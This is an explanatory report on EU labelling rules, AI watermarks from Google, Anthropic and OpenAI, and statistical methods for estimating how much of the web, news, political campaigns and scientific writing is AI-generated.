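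Companies may restrict access to text detectors because unreliable results could mislead the public. Experts can still use them, including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. A university could check a student's essay, but the student could not run the same test to dispute the result. The Code allows this restriction only until better methods for text become standard.

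The Code leaves trace-based detection optional on the grounds that it is not yet mature. Pangram, a trace-based detector, missed at most 2% of any model's whole passages in Jabarian and Imas's tests, while OpenAI's watermark detector misses about 5% of 400-token passages. But the law requires more than a high detection rate on unedited text. A trace-based detector can fail when a new model appears, and nobody can calculate its false positive rate in advance.

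Text watermarks don't clearly meet the law's requirements either. A May 2026 study of text marking for the European Commission described existing techniques as promising, which is weaker than calling them reliable. Its definition of reliability includes how hard a mark is to learn and forge.

The law also requires visible labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). A publisher can leave the label off such text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Deepfakes have no such exemption, so a news site that illustrates an AI-drafted article with a deepfake may need to label only the picture.

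### Which companies mark what

| Company | Text watermark | Image watermark | Public detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini, since 2024 | SynthID | Images, video and audio |
| Anthropic | Claude, worldwide, since August 2026 | None described; files carry signed metadata | Signed metadata in files |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, from October 2026; optional for developers | SynthID, since May 2026 | Images and audio |

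Anthropic first marked text from new Claude models and planned from the start to add the mark to older ones. Its help page now lists 19 models. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Text from Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services also carries the mark. The mark contains nothing that identifies a user or a conversation.

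In August 2024, OpenAI confirmed that it had a text watermark it had not released. The Decoder (2024) reports that OpenAI considered the watermark trivial to get around, because it worked poorly on text that had been translated or rewritten by another model. The company also worried that the mark could unfairly affect people who use ChatGPT to improve their English.

OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a rollout over the following weeks to eligible EU users on every type of plan. Developers anywhere can turn the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default. OpenAI has not decided whether to make it standard worldwide. Hamamoto cites a press report that changing 10% of the words to synonyms cut textGrain's detection rate from about 92% to 66%.

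OpenAI has marked images for longer and describes no regional limit on those marks. It began attaching signed metadata to DALL-E 3 images in 2024. It added Google's SynthID watermark to images in May 2026 and extended it to audio in July (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). If a website strips an image's metadata, the watermark may still show where the image came from.

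Claude's image files lack this backup. Anthropic describes watermarks for text and signed metadata for files, so a screenshot of a chart Claude drew would probably have neither.

### Checking for several companies' marks

Several companies now use SynthID for images, so one website can check for all of their marks. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the detector, which Google opened to the public on 7 October 2026, reads marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, and that Apple's will be added later. It accepts photographs, video and audio. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector bars bulk queries and deletes uploads once it returns a result, but keeps a signature of each file for 24 hours.

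No such shared detector exists for text. Anthropic and OpenAI use different watermarking methods, and Anthropic's key cannot reveal another company's mark even if that company uses the same method. Anyone checking an essay of unknown origin would have to query each company, and the false positives would add up. If five detectors each have a false positive rate of 1% and make independent errors, about 4.9% of human texts would trigger at least one. At a rate of 0.1%, which is closer to what Google reports for images, the total would be about 0.5%.

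IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that the Code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Signatories can use a common system that passes queries to the right detector, or put a publicly readable signpost in the content that identifies which detector to use.

A signpost identifying the company takes up little of an image's capacity, but in a text it uses some of the few bits available for the watermark. Identifying one of 16 companies takes four bits, which raises the entropy a text needs from about 20 bits to 24 at a false positive rate of one in a million, before accounting for any editing. If anyone can read the signpost, a forger can probably learn to copy it. A shared query system avoids both problems, but somebody has to run it.

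### What a missing mark shows

Hamamoto notes that there is no practical way to force a watermark onto a model that someone else has downloaded. The software that draws each token usually adds the text watermark, and whoever runs the model on their own computer chooses that software. The Code asks providers of open-source models only to advise users in the documentation against removing metadata.

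Makers of open image models can train the watermark into the decoder, as Meta's Stable Signature does, so that it comes with the downloaded model. Someone could still retrain or replace the decoder, but that takes more effort than using different software to sample a text model's tokens.

Signed metadata is harder to secure when a model runs on a user's own computer, because the signing key would have to be there too. Anyone who extracted the key could sign anything in the company's name. The Code therefore makes an exception for these models in its rules on protecting keys.

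A missing mark can also mean that a model predates watermarking, that the text is too short or that someone has edited it. A clean result is stronger evidence that an item isn't AI-made when more AI content is marked and the marks survive more often. Suppose that 30% of a collection is AI-made and a detector finds no mark on one item. The table shows the chance that this item is AI-made, first if 60% of AI items were marked when made and then if all were. The survival rates are Google's figure for images after ordinary changes and OpenAI's figures for text.

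| Item with no mark found | 60% of AI items marked | All AI items marked |
|---|---|---|
| Image after ordinary changes (99.98% of marks found) | 15% | Below 0.1% |
| Unedited 200-token text (80% found) | 18% | 8% |
| Text with a quarter of its words changed (17% found) | 28% | 26% |

The 30% and 60% figures are invented, but the pattern holds for other values. For images whose marks nobody has tried to remove, almost the only problem is generators that don't mark their output. If every company marked its pictures, finding no mark would be strong evidence that an image wasn't AI-generated. Universal marking would hardly help with edited text, because editing destroys most of the evidence.

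Even if every system marked its output, people could still remove the mark from an image. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* concludes that watermarks can realistically identify most content from popular models but will be of limited use in high-stakes settings. That seems right for both text and images, since someone planning a serious deception can choose a model that doesn't mark its output.

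Camera manufacturers are also adopting the C2PA standard, so a photographer can show an editor a signed file that came from a camera, and the editor doesn't have to rely on the absence of an AI mark. The editor would still need to examine the scene, because the signed file could be a photograph of a screen showing a fake. A word processor could sign a document in the same way, but the signature would show only which program saved the words, and the writer could have pasted them in from a chatbot.

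## Estimating how much of what people read and see is made by AI

Researchers can estimate how much of a collection is AI-generated even when they can't defend the verdict on any single article, because a detector's errors over thousands of articles are fairly predictable. If it wrongly flags 1% of human articles, they can subtract the expected number of false flags from the total without knowing which flags were wrong. Judging a social media account by hundreds of its posts relies on the same principle, but the articles in a collection come from many authors, only some of whom used AI.

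### Correcting a count for the detector's errors

A detector's flags include the AI items it catches and the human items it wrongly flags. If p is the prevalence,

flagged share = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a detector flags 12% of 10,000 articles. If its false positive rate is 1% and its true positive rate is 90%, the estimated prevalence of AI-generated articles is (12 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1), or 12.4%. This is close to the share flagged because the false positives and the misses nearly cancel out. If many of the writers used rewriting tools and the true positive rate has fallen to 60%, the estimate rises to 18.6%.

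Sampling error matters much less. With 10,000 random articles, it typically shifts the first estimate by no more than 0.7 percentage points. A sample of a million would cut that to 0.07 points, but the two estimates would still differ by six points.

When AI content is rare, estimates of its prevalence depend more on the detector's false positive rate (FPR) than on its true positive rate (TPR). If the detector flags only 2% of articles, an FPR of 1% implies a prevalence of 1.1%, and an FPR of 1.5% implies 0.6%. Researchers can measure the FPR on similar articles from before 2022, but they usually have to take the TPR from test sets.

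Estimates of changes in prevalence are more reliable than estimates of prevalence itself. If a detector's error rates stay the same from one year to the next, the FPR subtracted from each year's flagged share cancels out, and the change in prevalence is the change in the flagged share divided by TPR − FPR.

### Text and images in political campaigns

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, measured AI text and AI images from the same group of people, candidates in American federal, state and local elections. Starting from a list of 12,977 names, they collected the candidates' websites, emails and posts on X from 2023 to 2025. They used Pangram to detect AI text and GPT-5.4-mini, a general OpenAI model that accepts pictures, to detect AI images.

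| Channel | Text flagged | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign websites | 7.5% of 12,206 | 10.5% of 464 |
| Posts on X | 8.2% of 15,714 | 6.1% of 104,098 |
| Emails | 3.7% of 2,076 | Not measured |
| All channels | 7.6% of 29,996 | 6.1% of 104,562 |

Campaigns seem to use AI slightly more for text than for images, but the text and image detectors make such different errors that the comparison is unreliable. Pangram's false positives are rare enough to ignore here. Posts on X averaged only 125 tokens, so Pangram probably missed some that were AI-generated. The 7.6% figure, which includes texts Pangram labelled "mixed", is therefore more likely too low than too high.

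The image figure is much less certain. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 340 images that an earlier study had labelled, half of them AI-generated. AI images that the model missed made up 16.5% of the test set, and other images that it wrongly flagged made up 5.2%, so the TPR was about 67% and the FPR about 10%. At that FPR, the model would flag about 10% of a collection that contained no AI images. It flagged only 6.1% of the campaign images, so the correction gives a negative prevalence.

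The FPR on campaign images must therefore be below 6.1%, perhaps because the test images were harder or some of their labels were wrong. With a TPR of 67%, the true share would be 9.1% if the FPR were zero and 1.8% if it were 5%. The researchers call the model conservative because its misses outnumbered its false flags in testing, but half of the test images were AI-generated. In a collection with few AI images, false flags can easily outnumber misses. Running the model on campaign images from before 2022 would show how often it flags real ones.

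The changes over time are more reliable. The researchers scored each candidate from 0 to 1 on the amount of AI content across text and images. Average scores rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and for both chambers of state legislatures. Incumbents scored about 20% lower than challengers.

Between 2019 and 2025, 26 states passed laws that ban deceptive AI content in elections or require its disclosure. The researchers compared candidates within states and election years and found no overall link between these laws and the amount of AI content. Federal candidates covered by a law used modestly less AI content, though they caution that the law may not be the reason.

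Candidates almost never disclosed their use of AI. The researchers found a disclosure on one website and on none of 505 posts with a flagged image. Another 129 candidates had reported spending on AI tools, and the detectors found no AI content from about half of them. Most of these tools were for contacting voters or logistics, so this is weak evidence of how much the detectors missed.

### Other ways to count images

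Gueorguieva and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 12% of the images in ordinary users' posts on X about the 2024 presidential election were AI-generated. The study that produced this estimate used GPT-4o to flag AI-generated images and reported a "false positive rate" of 6.5%. Assuming the 12% is not already corrected for false positives, the corrected share is about 6% if the model wrongly flagged 6.5% of real images, or about 11% if 6.5% of its flags were wrong.

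A researcher could instead count images that carry a watermark or signed metadata. False positives would be very rare, so the count would be a minimum. If 6% of a site's images carried a mark, and 60% of AI images had a mark that survived, then 10% of the site's images would be AI-generated. But nobody knows what share of AI images have a surviving mark, because it depends on how many people use generators that don't mark their output and how often websites strip metadata.

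Trace-based detectors can count unmarked images too, but they miss many images from generators they haven't seen. On *WildAIGC-Bench*, the set of fakes from news reports and fact-checks, visual detectors averaged a TPR of 28% and an FPR of 12%. Suppose such a detector flags 15% of a collection. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimate that 19% of the collection is AI-generated, but if the FPR on that collection is actually 10%, the estimate rises to 28%. Because the TPR and FPR are so close, an error of one point in the FPR changes the estimate by about five points.

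### Web pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The sample covers 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web taken since January 2019 by Common Crawl, a non-profit archive. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

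The estimate depends heavily on the thirty snapshots from before 2022. The researchers had set their main detector, an open version of Pangram, to a false positive rate of 1% on standard test texts, but on pages from before 2022 it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those in both English and another language. These false positives clustered on particular sites, so page templates probably triggered them. Without the old pages as a baseline, a researcher might have concluded that AI had written more than a quarter of the bilingual web in 2019.

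The measured TPR also depends on the choice of test texts. Including a test set from the same source as the detector's training data would have raised the TPR on fully AI-generated English from about 73% to 90% and lowered the prevalence estimate by roughly a fifth.

The 17.0% estimate for pages with no English is less reliable. It relies on a TPR of 36%, which was measured on text from 2023 models in a few languages, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that the test didn't include. If the true TPR were 50%, the estimate would fall to about 12%.

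The Pew Research Center got a much lower figure with the same open detector. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) report that it flagged 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* gives 32.8% for English-only pages from a month later.

| Type of site | Pew, flagged in the first half of 2026 | *The uneven rise*, estimate for August 2026 |
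|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Pew did not correct for detector errors, but that explains little of the gap. Its detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. With a true positive rate of 73%, correcting Pew's 10% estimate would raise it to 12.5%. Differences in how the researchers processed the pages probably matter more. Pew ran each page's body text through the detector and chose a threshold that matched Pangram's commercial product. The other team extracted the main text, set its own threshold and excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters, which removed 42% of the archive. In both studies, .com pages were about twice as likely as .org pages to contain AI text, and pages on university and government sites were far less likely to contain it.

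Estimates for new pages are higher, because the web holds a lot of old text. Pew's detector flagged 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10% to 15% of all pages have a date. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* cites an estimate from the company Graphite that nearly half of English-language articles are now mainly AI-generated.

### Newspapers and Wikipedia

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The detector Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, 9.1% in total. To check for false positives, the researchers ran it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, and it flagged five, a false positive rate of 0.1%. After correcting for false positives and missed articles, the total is 9.2% if Pangram catches 98%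 of AI articles and 12.9% if it catches 70%.

The study also shows that detectors can disagree about individual articles but agree on the total. If GPTZero disagreed with Pangram across the whole collection as often as it did on the 1,000 articles the researchers compared, it would also have flagged about 9% of the collection. GPTZero rejected about a fifth of Pangram's AI labels, but the articles Pangram labeled human are so much more common that flagging a small share of them would make up the difference.

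Pangram flagged 8% of the articles in English and 31% of those in other languages, most of them in Spanish. The researchers tested whether machine translation could explain the difference and found that translating articles usually lowered Pangram's scores. They also found fabricated quotes, wrong dates or other false claims in 41 of 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 5 of 100 labelled human. Of 200 flagged articles they examined, seven disclosed the use of AI.

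A 2024 study of Wikipedia by Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff subtracted an estimated false positive rate (FPR) from the share of articles that detectors flagged, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They did not then divide by the true positive rate minus the FPR, so their result is a lower bound on the share of AI-generated articles.

### Estimating without judging any document

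Two other methods use word frequencies and never classify a single text. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, treat a collection as a mixture of human and AI sentences. They start with texts known to be human and texts that a model wrote, and measure how often each word appears in the sentences of each kind. If α is the AI share of the collection, then

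probability of a sentence = (1 − α) × probability in human text + α × probability in AI text.

The method tries different values of α and keeps the one that makes the whole collection most probable. Suppose a word such as "commendable" appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 2% of the sentences in the collection. That word alone would suggest an α of (2 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 25%. This calculation is the same correction formula, with the word used as a very weak detector. Combining thousands of words gives a much steadier estimate.

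The researchers applied the method to peer reviews for four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, reports that language models wrote or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and in reviews by people who reported low confidence.

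*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that the method's error was below 3.5% in earlier tests and that proofreading by a model raised the estimate only slightly. Those tests can't show whether the AI reference texts resemble what people really produce. For *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* (2026), Chen, He and colleagues made their reference texts by having GPT-3.5 Turbo reduce 7,200 abstracts from 2020 and 2021 to notes and then write new abstracts from those notes. A scientist in 2026 would probably use a newer model and might only ask it to polish a draft. If that model used "commendable" in 3% of sentences, the estimate in the example would be 50% instead of 25%.

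The other method is to count excess words, which requires no AI reference texts. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths in the Covid pandemic. For each word, they took the share of biomedical abstracts containing it in 2021 and 2022, extended the trend to 2024 and compared the result with the actual share. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected. "Potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected, which suggests that models had processed at least 4.5% of that year's abstracts.

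The share of abstracts containing at least one of 222 rarer words was 11.1 percentage points above the trend. For a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "notably", the excess was 11.0 points. The published version, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), raised the minimum estimate of LLM-assisted writing to 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, and to 40% in some groups of abstracts.

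Vocabulary also changes for other reasons, so the researchers repeated the analysis for every year from 2013. During the pandemic, up to 189 excess words appeared in a year, nearly all related to the pandemic itself, such as "remdesivir". In the first half of 2024 there were 382, nearly all of them style words such as "delves". A new research topic could not easily explain why scientists in every field suddenly started using such words.

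### Scientific papers

The excess-word count is a minimum because many AI-edited abstracts don't contain the word in question. If h is the share of human texts containing a word, m the share of AI-edited texts containing it, and q the share of the collection, then

AI-edited share = (q − h) ÷ (m − h).

Nobody can observe m, the share of AI-edited abstracts that contain a given word, but it cannot exceed 1. The AI-edited share of all abstracts is therefore at least (q − h) ÷ (1 − h), where q is the share of all abstracts that contain the word and h is the share expected without AI. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, against an expected 33%. The formula gives a minimum of 17 ÷ 67, or 25%, compared with 17% from subtracting h from q alone.

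Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, chose word groups so large that nearly every AI-edited paper should contain at least one of the words, so m should be close to 1 and the minimum close to the true share. They applied this method to 1.19 million open-access papers and estimated that 89% of those from December 2025 had signs of AI-assisted writing.

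| Estimate for 2024 | Texts | AI-assisted share |
|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | At least 13.5% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 31% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | 52% |

*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) compared earlier estimates and estimated that around 10% of all papers published in 2024 were LLM-assisted. Most of the earlier estimates were minimums, so the higher figures don't contradict them. Surveys also support the higher figures. In one from mid-2025, cited by Holzwarth and colleagues, more than 70% of respondents used language models for writing assistance.

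The 89% is the share of papers in which a model wrote or edited some part of the text. A typical paper has about 5,000 words, and one polished paragraph could be enough for it to be counted. In random passages of 255 words, the December figure was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods sections.

### Why the estimates can be wrong

Excess-word estimates assume that people's own vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend, but Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that people have begun to use words typical of chatbots in their speech. In the researchers' data, one group of 251 words appeared in 83% of papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025, which gives an AI-assisted share of 12 ÷ 17, or 71%. If human authors had picked up enough of these words to raise the 83% to 88%, the share would be 58%. The researchers' simulation recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but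 it took the human frequencies as known, so it didn't test the assumption about people's vocabulary.

People can also avoid words associated with AI, and companies can train models to use them less. In Pew's data, typical AI vocabulary on recent web pages fell from 28 to 26 uses per 10,000 words between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of .com pages that the detector flagged rose from 6.6% to 9.4%. Counting only those words would have suggested that AI use was falling.

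Detectors have a similar problem, because a new model can suddenly lower their TPR, as GPT-5 did for classifiers trained on text from its predecessors. Researchers who keep using the old TPR will report a drop in AI use that never happened, but if they update the detector, the old and new figures may not be comparable. The web study allows each detector's error rates to change only once, after 2021, which is unlikely to capture the effect of five years of new models.

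The pre-2022 baseline is also getting older, and some collections, such as a website founded in 2024, never had one. Photographs from 2019 are an imperfect baseline for images because phone cameras now process pictures much more heavily.

Hidden AI use lowers every estimate, and some groups may hide it better than others. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 37% of 2025 papers from mainly English-speaking countries were AI-assisted, compared with 72% of those from elsewhere. Kobak and colleagues point out that native English speakers may be better at noticing and deleting a chatbot's odd word choices, so the real difference could be smaller.

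The most confusion comes from how studies define AI-generated text. The web study's 24% includes pages that a person wrote and a model edited, and the newspaper study's 9.1% includes articles that mix human and AI writing. It would be badly misleading to report that AI "wrote" 89% of biomedical papers.

### Volume and influence

These studies count items, and most items have very few readers. In the newspaper study, Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones, so the share of AI text an average reader sees is probably lower than the overall 9.1%.

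The web study found a similar pattern. It ranked sites by PageRank, which estimates how often someone following links at random would land on them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the highest-ranked sites and 27.5% on the lowest-ranked. The highest-ranked sites hold about 4% of pages but would receive 30% of these random visits. Weighting pages by those visits instead of counting them equally would lower the overall share from 24% to between 16% and 21%. However, real readers don't follow links at random, and the archive leaves out most social media, private pages and short posts.

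A small amount of AI text can also appear in influential places. At *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles. Guests, including senators and Nobel laureates, wrote many of the flagged pieces. A senator who has a chatbot polish an article might have made the same argument without it, so the count shows only that AI affected the wording.

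An article labelled as human can still contain AI-generated text. Pangram gave that label to an article in the *Calexico Chronicle* containing a quotation that seemed to be AI-generated, and probably already was when the reporter received it. The fake picture of Mitch McConnell in hospital would add one image to any count, however many people saw it.

Combining prevalence estimates with audience figures would show how much AI content people encounter, but experiments are needed to test whether it changes what they think. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite one in which voters who saw a notice that campaign material was made with AI rated the candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy.
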